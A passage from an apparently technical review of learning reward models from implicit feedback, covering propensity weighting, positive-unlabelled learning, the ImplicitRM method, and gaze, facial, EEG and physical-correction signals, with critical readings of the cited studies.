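| Raw copy rate | 30% | 4% |
| Copy rate divided by the true propensity (50%, 5%) | 60% | 80% |
| Copy rate divided by a wrong propensity (50%, 10%) | 60% | 40% |

Factual answers have a much higher raw copy rate, although users liked the conversational ones more. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad would learn this wrong ranking, and 760 of its 960 negative examples from conversation would be answers that users liked. Dividing each raw rate by the true propensity recovers the true share of liked answers. But if the developer assumes that users copy 10% of the conversational answers they like, the estimated share for conversation falls to 40% and the ranking is wrong again.

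### Inverse propensity weighting

Dividing by the propensity gives each copy a weight of $1/e(x)$, which statisticians call inverse propensity weighting. Each factual copy counts as 2 liked answers and each conversational copy as 20, so the totals are $300 \times 2 = 600$ and $40 \times 20 = 800$. The method is unbiased, meaning it gives the right total on average, as long as the propensities are correct and none is zero. If users never copied conversational answers, no weight could recover how many of those answers they liked.

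Large weights magnify random variation. The number of copies of conversational answers would typically vary by about 6 either way, and a weight of 20 turns that into a variation of 124 liked answers, or 12 percentage points. For factual answers, the same calculation gives 3 points. The true gap of 20 points could therefore easily disappear in a sample of this size.

Large weights also magnify errors in the propensities. If the developer sets the propensity for factual answers at 49% instead of 50%, the estimate rises from 60% to 61%. The same one-point error for conversation, 4% instead of 5%, raises the estimate from 80% to 100%. *PUe* (2026), which applies such weights to deep learning, also warns that the bias can become large when a wrong propensity is close to zero.

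### Position bias

The best-tested use of these weights is in web search, where people click high results more often partly because they see them first. This is position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, assume in their simplest model that a searcher clicks a result if they look at it and it is relevant. The propensity $p_k$ is then the probability that they look at position $k$. To score a new ranking method on $n$ old searches, they compute

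$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{searches}}\ \sum_{\text{clicked } d} \frac{\text{position of } d \text{ in the new ranking}}{p_{\text{position of } d \text{ in the old ranking}}}$$

A lower score is better because it means the new method puts relevant results nearer the top. If searchers look at position 10 a tenth as often as position 1, a click at position 10 counts ten times as much. Only clicked results enter the sum, so the scoring needs no confirmed negatives. It also still works with some mistaken clicks, as long as people who look at a result are more likely to click it if it's relevant.

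Joachims and colleagues estimated the propensities in a seven-day experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with the one at a random position from 1 to 21. Suppose top results get clicks in 40% of searches when they stay in place and 10% when they move to position 5. Their relevance hasn't changed, so searchers must look at position 5 a quarter as often as position 1. The smallest propensity they found was about 0.12 times that of the top position. These ratios are enough to compare ranking methods, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which method scores best.

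They then trained one ranking method with these weights and another without them, on 21 days of clicks, and mixed both methods' results in live searches. Searchers favoured the weighted method in 95 searches and the unweighted one in 60, with 102 ties. In simulations, more data steadily improved the weighted method but not the unweighted one, whose error came from bias rather than chance. With little data, the unweighted method did better until the researchers capped the largest weights. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could make the weighted method worse than no correction. The mistaken 10% in the copying example is an overestimate. The order is still wrong, but 40% is much closer to the truth than 4%.

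A later test on a much larger system was less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) tested the usual corrections on logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, the largest public dataset with both clicks and expert ratings, and found no clear improvement. Judged by the expert ratings, every method trained on clicks did worse than simple baselines such as BM25, a word-matching formula, even when the method had the BM25 score as an input. Experts and searchers may want different things, so poor agreement with experts doesn't prove that the corrections failed. But a correction that works on one search engine may not work on another.

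### Positive and unlabelled data

A separate line of work in machine learning studies datasets with some confirmed positives and no confirmed negatives, and treats the remaining examples as unlabelled instead of negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have been tested.

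Most methods in this field assume that every positive example is equally likely to be labelled. Under that assumption, a developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict copies, then divide its output by the share of liked answers that users copy to estimate the chance that a user liked an answer. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the answers, so the classifier ranks them correctly even without this step.

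In the worked example, this assumption fails badly. Users copied 340 of the 1,400 answers they liked, or 24%. Dividing both copy rates by 24% gives an estimate that users liked 124% of factual answers, which is impossible, and 16% of conversational ones. The estimates also still rank the two kinds of answer in the wrong order. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) lets the propensity vary with each example's features, and reports better results from learning the propensities than from assuming a constant one.

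Bekker and Davis also describe a compromise, in which the propensity varies but always rises with the probability that the example is positive. For instance, people may be more likely to click on the advertisements that interest them most. The ranking then stays correct without any adjustment. This assumption is plausible among answers of the same kind, since a user is more likely to copy an excellent refund rule than a mediocre one. It doesn't hold between factual and conversational answers, because users like the conversational ones more but copy them less.

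### How ImplicitRM works

ImplicitRM puts two small networks on top of a frozen language model. For each answer, one estimates the probability $y$ that the user likes it, and the other estimates the probability $t$ that the user would act. A copied answer belongs to the positive-active group with certainty. For an uncopied answer, the method divides the probability among the other groups:

$$\phi_{PP} = \frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}, \qquad \phi_{NA} = \frac{(1-y)t}{1-yt}, \qquad \phi_{NP} = \frac{(1-y)(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

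The denominator is the probability that the user copies nothing. (The actual formulas add a tiny constant to keep training stable.) With the true values from the example, an uncopied factual answer has a $0.6 \times 0.5 / 0.7 = 43\%$ chance of being one the user liked. The chance for an uncopied conversational answer is $0.8 \times 0.95 / 0.96 = 79\%$. These match the 300 in 700 and 760 in 960 in the table.

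Each network then has its own loss, averaged over all $N$ answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{like}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \big[(\phi_{PA}+\phi_{PP})\log y + (\phi_{NA}+\phi_{NP})\log(1-y)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \big[(\phi_{PA}+\phi_{NA})\log t + (\phi_{PP}+\phi_{NP})\log(1-t)\big]$$

A conversational answer that the user doesn't copy therefore counts as 79% of a liked answer and 21% of a disliked one. Training alternates between computing the group probabilities from the current networks and adjusting the networks with those probabilities held fixed. After training, the liking network serves as the reward model.

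Wang and colleagues prove that if the group probabilities are correct, the liking loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss they would compute if they knew what every user liked. This is because $\phi_{PA}+\phi_{PP}$ is then the true probability that the user liked the answer, given whether they copied it. Across the factual answers, this probability averages $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.43 = 0.6$, which is the true share of answers that users liked.

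### What the experiments tested

The researchers had no real copies to train on, so they took three datasets with explicit ratings, labelled each answer as liked if its rating was above the median and disliked otherwise, and simulated the users' actions. On the test data, they compared the predictions with the original labels using $R^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

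| Dataset | What the rating measures | Uncopied treated as disliked | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | Overall quality | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The gain over the best existing methods is only 0.03 to 0.04. The gain over the naive method is large, but it shrinks as users act more often. On UltraFeedback, it fell from about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the answers they liked to 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

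The simulation leaves out the problem that motivates the method. A simulated user's chance of acting depended only on whether they liked the answer, and the researchers then hid or revealed positive signals at random to reach a chosen rate. Every liked answer therefore had the same chance of appearing in the data, whether the request was for a fact or a chat. The naive method's scores should then be too low but in roughly the right order. Because $R^2$ penalises scores that are too low, some of ImplicitRM's gain may come from fixing the scale.

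A second experiment suggests that the ranking improved too. Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model with a method that compares several answers to the same request, so scores that are uniformly too low should matter little. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 84% of responses were safe with the naive reward model, 91% with the best rival and 93% with ImplicitRM.

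It's hard to tell which part of ImplicitRM produces the gain. The researchers tested one variant that ignores hidden positives by setting $\phi_{PP}$ to zero, and another that stops the action network from learning. Both did worse than the full method, by 0.07 to 0.14 in $R^2$. However, the text and the results table label the two variants in opposite ways, so it's unclear which score belongs to which. The scores are also hard to explain. With $\phi_{PP}=0$, every uncopied answer counts as fully disliked, which makes the liking loss identical to the naive one. That variant should therefore have scored about 0.12 on HelpSteer, but the two variants scored 0.24 and 0.22.

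### One copy rate, many explanations

The theorem requires correct group probabilities, but the log doesn't contain enough information to find them. A copy rate of 30% is equally consistent with users liking 60% of the answers and copying half of those, liking 30% and copying all of those, or liking every answer and copying 30%.

ImplicitRM's training can't correct a wrong guess about this. Suppose the networks reach $y=1$ and $t=0.3$ for factual answers. Then $\phi_{PP} = 1 \times 0.7/0.7 = 1$, so every uncopied answer counts as liked and the liking loss keeps $y$ at 1. The same happens for any pair whose product equals the copy rate, because the average weight on "liked" is

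$$yt + (1-yt)\cdot\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt} = y$$

Exchanging $y$ and $t$ also turns each loss into the other. The two networks have the same design, so the one labelled "liking" could learn the propensity instead and rank factual answers (50%) above conversational ones (5%). The starting weights and when training stops may favour one solution, but they aren't evidence about what users liked.

Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, call it "clearly impossible in general" to recover the class probability when the data show only its product with an unknown propensity. They prove that if both functions are logistic curves in the example's features, the data determine the two curves but not which is which. To tell them apart, they assume that one curve's coefficients are larger in total than the other's. *Joint empirical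 risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) attributes the same difficulty to modelling both functions with one family of curves. A neural network can fit almost any shape, so using one gives up even the constraint that the logistic form provides.

Search engines can avoid the problem because the same page can appear in different positions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this into an exact test in *Identifiability Matters*. The test uses a graph with a dot for each condition that affects whether people notice a result, such as its position. A line joins two dots if at least one item has appeared under both conditions. If the click rates are accurate, the data determine relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if the lines connect all the dots into one network. If one dot has no lines, a developer can show an item from that condition under another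 and collect clicks on it. They can also assume that people are equally likely to notice a result under both conditions, which needs no new data but introduces an error if the assumption is false.

The copying example fails the test. Factual and conversational answers are two separate dots, and no answer can be moved from one to the other, because what makes an answer conversational affects both how much people like it and how often they copy it. Treating the two propensities as equal would connect the two dots, but that assumption produced the impossible 124%.

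### Where the missing information can come from

The most direct remedy is to ask a random sample of users whether they liked the answer. Suppose 160 of 200 users say they liked a conversational answer. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) states that the propensity equals the labelling rate divided by the probability of being positive. With a copy rate of 4%, the propensity is $0.04/0.80 = 5\%$. The 200 replies alone estimate the share of liked answers to within about 3 points, which is more precise than the estimate from the 1,000 log entries, even with a known propensity. The log becomes useful when the developer applies the estimated propensity to millions of other answers, but this works only if those answers have about the same propensity.

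Ratings give a biased sample of users' opinions when users choose which items to rate. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, asked users of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service to rate ten randomly chosen songs each. Among 5,400 users who had already rated songs on their own, ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs they had chosen to rate. When someone had rated the same song both ways, the ratings mostly agreed, so the difference came mainly from which songs people had rated. Some of the difference arose because users could steer the station towards music they liked. But in a survey, 65% also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, and 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt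 neutral about. A prompt shown at random removes this choice of songs, but users can still ignore the prompt, and some groups ignore it more than others.

Randomised display also provides information, and it doesn't always need a new experiment. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) estimates position bias from pages that a company's existing ranking systems put in different positions. In simulations, the estimates were worse when the systems were similar, because they ranked fewer pages differently. A chat service could show its copy button to a random half of users. This would measure how much the button affects copying of the same answers, but not how the propensity differs between factual answers and casual conversation.

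Several signals together can sometimes show roughly how many answers users liked when one signal alone can't. Suppose users copy 40 of the 1,000 conversational answers, thank the assistant for 100, and do both for 5. If they copy and thank only when they like an answer, and the two acts are independent among liked answers, then the 5 copies among the 100 thanked answers imply that users copy about 5% of the answers they like. They therefore liked about $40/0.05 = 800$ answers. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If expressive users tend to do both and the overlap is 10 instead of 5, the estimate drops to 400.

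A developer without any of these data has to rely on assumptions about structure. One option that Bekker and Davis describe is to find a subset in which every example is positive, because the labelling rate there equals the propensity. For a chat assistant, this might be simple sums that it always gets right. The copy rate for sums would then be the propensity for sums, but it would be little help in estimating how often people copy a joke. Another option is to assume that liked and disliked answers never look alike. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that this assumption fails when the recorded features don't determine the class. In chat logs they often don't, since two users can disagree about the same answer.

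## Do gaze, mouse movements and bodily signals reveal preferences?

Someone who reads an answer and does nothing else still moves their eyes, probably moves the mouse, and may frown or smile. Almost every answer a person reads produces such signals, so they could provide evidence about users who never copy, rate or reply. But people look at things for many reasons, so a developer first has to find out which patterns correlate with liking an answer.

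Sensors record positions, images or voltages. Developers turn these into features, which are numbers that summarise the behaviour and serve as input to a model.

| Signal | Equipment | Raw record | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, in a laboratory | Eye tracker near the screen | Point of gaze, 60 times a second | Time and number of pauses on each word |
| Gaze, at home | Webcam and software that estimates where the user looks | Estimated point of gaze, about 10 times a second | Time on each answer, furthest character reached |
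| Mouse | Code in the web page | Cursor position, about 10 times a second | The same as for webcam gaze |
| Face | Video camera | 30 images a second | Head movements and small muscle movements, such as a raised eyebrow |
| Brain | Cap with 32 or 64 electrodes (electroencephalography, EEG) | Voltage at the scalp, 1,000 times a second | Probability that the person noticed an error or is dissatisfied |

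### Mouse and webcam recordings of people reading answers

For IFLLM, a dataset released in June 2026, Chang and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker chose a topic, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the page. In 695 comparisons, workers saw answers from two language models side by side and said which was better. WebGazer, a browser-based program calibrated at the start of each session, estimated their gaze from the webcam. The researchers kept data from 59 workers.

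At each measurement, the site recorded which character of an answer the worker's gaze was on and which character the cursor was on. The researchers used these records to compute features such as the time spent on each answer, the furthest character reached, and the average position in each of 20 equal time intervals. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which answer the worker would choose. For comparison, they trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on the text of the question and answers.

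| Input | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | ModernBERT | 55.5% |
| Text, mouse and gaze | ModernBERT | 59.0% |
| All features | Random forest | 60.7% |
| Best features, without mouse | Random forest | 60.9% |
| Best features, without gaze | Random forest | 62.7% |
| Best features, with both | Random forest | 64.2% |

These preferences were hard to predict from text because all the answers came from capable models and seldom contained obvious errors. Without training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 53% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

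The rise from 55.5% to 64.2% overstates what the traces contributed. The two figures come from different kinds of model, and ModernBERT gained only 3.5 points from the same mouse and gaze features. The researchers also chose the 50 best features by fitting a forest to all 695 comparisons, including those later used for testing. This selection favoured features that fit the test comparisons by chance. The forest that used every feature avoided this problem and reached 60.7%. With 695 comparisons, chance can easily shift an accuracy by 2 points, so the difference between 62.7% and 64.2% isn't firm evidence that gaze helps.

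Traces were much less useful for scoring one answer on its own. This task is closer to the one a developer would face, since most chat products show one answer at a time. A random forest used to predict the worker's rating of a single answer from 1 to 5 explained only about 5% of the variation. Workers rarely changed their rating within a session, and some rated everything higher than others did. The forest was better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 62.9% accuracy on 248 comparisons.

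### Why the version without gaze trained better models

Chang and colleagues next used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. They first trained the models to imitate all the collected answers, then applied a form of DPO that gives more weight to preferences the reward model predicts with higher confidence. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after DPO.

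| Source of the preferences | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.108 |
| Forest without mouse | 0.111 |
| ModernBERT, text only | 0.122 |
| Forest with mouse and gaze | 0.189 |
| Forest without gaze | 0.345 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05. The forest without gaze did best, although it was slightly less accurate than the forest with both signals.

According to the researchers, the cursor followed workers' reading on long answers because they had to move it into the answer box to scroll. With short answers the cursor could rest anywhere, and the forest relied more on gaze. Webcam gaze is noisy, and the researchers suspect that the forest learned some of the noise, which harmed the results for longer answers. The results by length fit this explanation. Without gaze, the gains were 0.22 for short answers, 0.39 for medium ones and 0.43 for long ones. With gaze,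 they were 0.20, 0.13 and 0.23.

It's still odd that a forest fitted to noise predicts held-out choices at least as well. The feature selection might explain this. A gaze feature that fits these 695 comparisons by chance would raise the measured accuracy without adding anything useful to the training. Repeating the selection for each test, with that test's comparisons left out, would show whether this happened.

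The low gain from workers' own choices doesn't mean that tracking a mouse is better than asking. The forest learned what cursor movements mean from those same choices, so the method needs explicit labels first. The choices also came without a confidence score, so the researchers had to use ordinary DPO for them, which treats a pick like any other even when the worker barely prefers that answer. The training method therefore changed along with the source of the preferences.

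The evaluation also has weaknesses. The scores come from a language model, and the human check covered only 30 questions and one of the eight trained models. That check used the forest with gaze, so no person judged the version that did best. People rated the model 0.38 points higher after training with the forest's preferences. For training with the text-only preferences, the change is −0.41 in one of the paper's tables and −0.05 in another. On the same 30 questions, GPT-4.1 mini gave both versions the same gain of 0.47, so its scores did not show the difference that people noticed.

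A more basic concern is that workers marked their preferences on the page where the site tracked the mouse. The questions were below the answers, so a cursor moving towards a button could reveal the choice. Chang and colleagues tried to exclude the periods when workers were marking preferences or typing, but they had to estimate when those periods began and ended, and some features covered the whole session, including these periods. Among the features for the 20 stretches of time, the forest kept mostly those from the beginning and the end, and the end is when a worker is most likely to be moving towards a button. A cleaner test would ask for the preference on a separate page after tracking had stopped.

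Most of the data also come from a few people, as 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. The researchers split the comparisons into training and test sets but do not mention keeping each worker in only one set, so the forest may partly have learned individual habits. Giving the forest the identities of the most active workers did not improve its predictions, which is mildly reassuring.

### Laboratory eye tracking

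A dedicated eye tracker is more precise than a webcam. When people read, their eyes pause on a word (a fixation) and then jump to another. Researchers usually measure the length of the first fixation on a word, the number of fixations on it, and the total reading time, which is the combined length of those fixations.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the gaze of 24 people as they read pairs of answers and chose between them. Each person judged answers to 30 of the 360 prompts. The researchers calibrated the eye tracker on five points for each participant and repeated this until the error was small. Software located every word on the screen and assigned each fixation to the nearest one. Recorded gaze tends to drift up or down, which can place a fixation on the wrong line. If a fixation seemed to land on a different line and further right than the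 previous fixation, the software moved it back to the previous line. This corrects drift but also erases real glances at words further down. About half the words received no fixation.

The 24 readers spent longer per word on the rejected answers and fixated those words more often. The differences were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. If the differences between paired answers follow a bell curve, picking the answer with the shorter reading time per word would find the preferred one about 58% of the time. The preference labels came from the original dataset, so this result links the readers' eye movements to other people's preferences.

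Chang and colleagues reported that people spend more time on answers they like. This can be true even if people spend more time per word on answers they reject, because preferred answers in the laboratory study were longer. Suppose a preferred answer has 80 words and takes 0.50 seconds per word, while a rejected one has 60 words and takes 0.55. The reader spends 40 seconds on the preferred answer and 33 on the rejected one. A long time on an answer may reflect interest or just length, and a long look at a word may mean that it is difficult, surprising or wrong. A reward model that treated every long look as approval would therefore score confusing sentences too highly.

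Attention also differs from preference. *TraceMind* (2026) uses low-cost interaction traces to predict what users take in from text they produce with a language model, but a user can take in every word of a refund rule and still dislike it.

### Reward models with predicted gaze

Few developers can put an eye tracker in front of their users, so some researchers predict gaze from the text instead. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura et al., 2024) presents GazeReward, a method in which an existing model estimates how long a typical reader would look at each token. A small network converts these estimates into the format the reward model uses to represent text. The reward model takes both the text and the converted estimates as input and learns from ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

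This raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3 8B from 65.5% to 71.5% on OASST1, a set of conversations rated by volunteers. On HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 62.4%. These results are from the best of several versions, and the test sets contained only about 400 pairs each.

The gains are useful, but no user's eyes were involved. The predicted gaze $g$ is a function of the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, so it contains no information that the text lacks:

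$$P(\text{preferred} \mid x, y, g) = P(\text{preferred} \mid x, y), \qquad g = f(x,y)$$

The left side would differ from the right if $g$ came from the person who made the choice. Here, predicted gaze can only make patterns in the text easier for the model to find, for example by marking long or unusual words. It can't show that the same answer bored one user and fascinated another. The predictions also lose some of the information in real gaze. In the OASST-ETC recordings, all three reading measures differed between preferred and rejected answers. In predicted gaze for the same answers, the differences were mostly smaller, and none was statistically significant for the answers on which all three readers agreed.

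The newest version changes how the predicted reading times enter the model. People take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, and readers of left-to-right scripts take in more on the right, about 14 or 15 letters compared with 3 or 4 on the left. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, therefore spread each token's reading time over its neighbours. The weight that token $i$ receives from token $j$ is proportional to

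$$k_{j \to i} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ has one value to the left and another to the right, and training sets both. In the version with the highest accuracy on OASST1, they averaged 0.80 and 3.47. A token one place to the left then gets 0.46 times the weight of the central token, while one four places to the right still gets 0.51 times.

Spreading the reading times raised accuracy from 69.2% to 74.8% on OASST1 and from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2. The resemblance to human reading explains little of this gain, because a symmetric spread reached 74.2% on OASST1, and the spread learned on HelpSteer2 was wider on the left. Smoothing may instead have made the model less sensitive to errors in individual predictions. The largest gain, from 65.7% to 74.2%, was on UltraFeedback, where the gaze was predicted and the ratings came from GPT-4, so neither came from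 a person.

Real gaze may reveal more about preferences between images, which people can compare at a glance. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) studies gaze during such comparisons.

### Facial reactions

A face can show approval or annoyance within a second, while the system is still acting. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers knew which events were good for the viewers. The researchers told them their reactions were being recorded for research, but did not ask them to teach the taxi.

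A program called OpenFace measured head position and facial muscle movements in each video frame. Further calculations picked out the rhythm of nods and shakes. A neural network then estimated from a short stretch of these measurements which of the three events the person had just seen. The stretch included the moments after the event, because reactions take time to appear.

To find out how much the faces revealed, six of the researchers watched the recordings with the events disguised and tried to rank the events from best to worst. They got about 60% of the pairs in the right order on average, where guessing gives 50%. The best got 78%, and one did worse than chance. The network also beat chance on new recordings of the same 17 people.

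In a live test with ten viewers, the taxi used their facial reactions to update its estimates of what each event was worth. It scored better than a randomly moving taxi with nine of them, and with seven its final estimates lead to the best possible driving. Beating random movement is easy, but none of these viewers had contributed to the training data.

The researchers also applied the network to people watching a robot sort rubbish, a task it had not seen. They averaged its scores over all the viewers to rank eight recordings of the robot. The ranking agreed fairly well with the true one (correlation 0.70). A household robot would usually have only one or two people to watch, so it couldn't average out individual differences.

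The meaning of a facial expression varies widely. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and they cite research on cultural differences in how people read expressions. Newer work suggests that a system may have to learn each person's face. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) filmed the wearer's chin with a camera worn around the neck and reconstructed the whole expression from that view. Their model detected robot errors better than one based on OpenFace and worked especially well on people whose reactions were already in its training data.

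*Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports that, outside the laboratory, people reacted visibly or audibly to 97.67% of a robot's errors. The sample may have been as small as 43 errors, since 42 out of 43 is 97.67%. For 58% of the errors, people also volunteered information about what had gone wrong.

A high reaction rate doesn't make a reaction good evidence of an error, because people also react when nothing is wrong. Suppose 5% of a robot's actions are errors, and people react to 98% of the errors and 20% of the correct actions. The probability that a reaction follows an error is

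$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.98}{0.05 \times 0.98 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = 0.21$$

Four out of five reactions would then follow a correct action. Reactions also change with experience. In the same study, people who saw several errors began to jeer at the robot and guess what it would get wrong next. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) warns that signals may change over longer use as people's understanding of the robot develops. The same reaction, such as a laugh, may therefore need a different interpretation ten minutes into an interaction than it did in the first minute.

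### Brain signals

When people notice an error, the electrical activity of their brain changes in a characteristic way, known as an error-related potential. It occurs without any deliberate act. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. The data came from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment while wearing a 32-electrode cap. Kim filtered the voltages and cut them into two-second windows. A small neural network then estimated the probability $p$ that each window contained an error response. The reward for the arm's action was

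$$r = 1 - p$$

The arm also received rewards for success and penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, it completed 39% of its test runs. With only those rewards and penalties, it completed none. With a hand-designed reward that also measured how closely it followed an ideal path, it completed 54%.

The network recognised error responses with 70% to 90% accuracy for most people, but barely better than chance for some. Even a weak signal can be enough for training. If the network is right 75% of the time, it still labels three quarters of the good actions as good and only a quarter of the bad ones, so the difference becomes clear over many repetitions.

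However, the 12 people never saw this arm. Kim replayed their old recordings during training, so the simulation needed some other way to detect the arm's mistakes. The experiment shows that an arm can learn from error signals as noisy as real brain recordings, but not that an observer's brain would reveal which of two acceptable paths they prefer.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured reactions to AI output directly from brain activity. Ten people wearing 64-electrode caps each looked at 130 generated images and marked them as satisfactory or not. The researchers used the signal from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, to avoid picking up preparation for the hand movement. The best model predicted the answer with 81% accuracy. Each person rated every image twice, and the researchers dropped images with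 inconsistent ratings. This removed cases where people were unsure, which are probably the hardest to predict.

They then built a system that reads the signal and, if the viewer seems dissatisfied, has a language model criticise the image and rewrite the prompt. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. But the 65% was for the first image alone, and the system could make several more. If every attempt had an independent 65% chance of success, retrying the failures once would give 88%, and retrying twice would give 96%. A fairer comparison would give the same number of rewrites to a system that ignores the brain signal.

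Zhang and colleagues intend the system for people who can't easily speak or move, such as those with motor neurone disease. All ten participants were healthy, so the study didn't test whether the system works for people with these difficulties. Anyone who can press a button can give the same yes or no that way with fewer errors.

### Calibration, layout and being watched

All these signals depend on the conditions in which they are measured. In the IFLLM data, people read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, while in the left-hand answer their attention moved to the end of the first line and the start of the next ones. Swapping the two answers would therefore change the attention recorded for the same text. Showing each answer equally often on both sides removes the average effect of position, but not the noise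 in each comparison.

Calibration fails for some people, and a worker with a bad webcam can produce the same record as one who skipped the text. In the IFLLM study, 39 of the original 83 workers fell below a minimum for how much of their gaze landed on the answers or how much of the text they had viewed. The researchers read these workers' written summaries and removed 24 of the workers, along with 9.4% of the tasks. Removing both kinds of worker makes the data cleaner but leaves out people with cheaper equipment. The brain and neck-camera results suggest that bodily signals work best with training data from each user, which could take more of the user's time to collect than rating a few answers. Some laws also limit emotion recognition and the use of biometric data.

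People may also behave differently when they know someone is recording them. The IFLLM workers had to keep their heads inside a green frame on the screen before they started, and the taxi viewers sat alone in a room without distractions. At home, someone may frown at a message from their bank while the assistant's answer is on the screen. Cui and colleagues add that people who know a system responds to their faces may change their expressions on purpose. A smile meant to steer a robot is explicit feedback, and a model trained on spontaneous smiles may misinterpret it.

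## What can be learned from physical corrections, recorded movement and arranged surroundings?

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug from a cabinet to a table, and a person sitting beside it pushes the arm down because the mug would break if it fell from that height. Most controllers let the arm give way and then steer it back to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. A push takes effort and has a direction, so it shows both that something is wrong and that the arm should be lower, which is more than a frown would show.

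### How one push changes the reward

The robot scores a path $\xi$ by adding up features along it, such as height above the table, and multiplying each total by a weight. Call the totals $\Phi(\xi)$ and the weights $\theta$. The person pushes at only one point, so the robot first estimates the whole path they would have liked:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the planned path, $U$ is the force, which is zero except at the moment of the push, and $\mu$ sets how far a given force shifts the path. The matrix $A$ penalises uneven changes, so its inverse spreads the shift smoothly to nearby points. The weights then move towards the features of the new path:

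$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

This rule approximates the Boltzmann choice model with a penalty for the effort of bending the path. The learning rate $\alpha$ is also the variance of the robot's prior, so a robot that is less sure of its starting weights learns more from each push.

Suppose the path has three points between a fixed start and a fixed end, each 40 cm above the table. A standard smoothness matrix penalises differences between neighbouring points. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use this kind of matrix in a longer version of the work:

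$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A push at the middle point uses the middle column of $A^{-1}$, which is (0.5, 1, 0.5). If the push lowers that point by 10 cm, its neighbours drop by 5 cm each. The heights become 35, 30 and 35 cm, and their sum falls by 20 cm. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight on height falls by $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$. If the weight started at zero, each extra centimetre of height now lowers the path's score by 0.2 points, and the robot replans the rest of the path using the new weight.

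The robot could follow the corrected path without updating its weights. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot that did this needed more corrections to keep coffee away from a laptop than one that updated its weights, which avoided the laptop unaided after four corrections. Learned weights also apply in new places, so a robot that has learned to stay low over one table will stay low over another.

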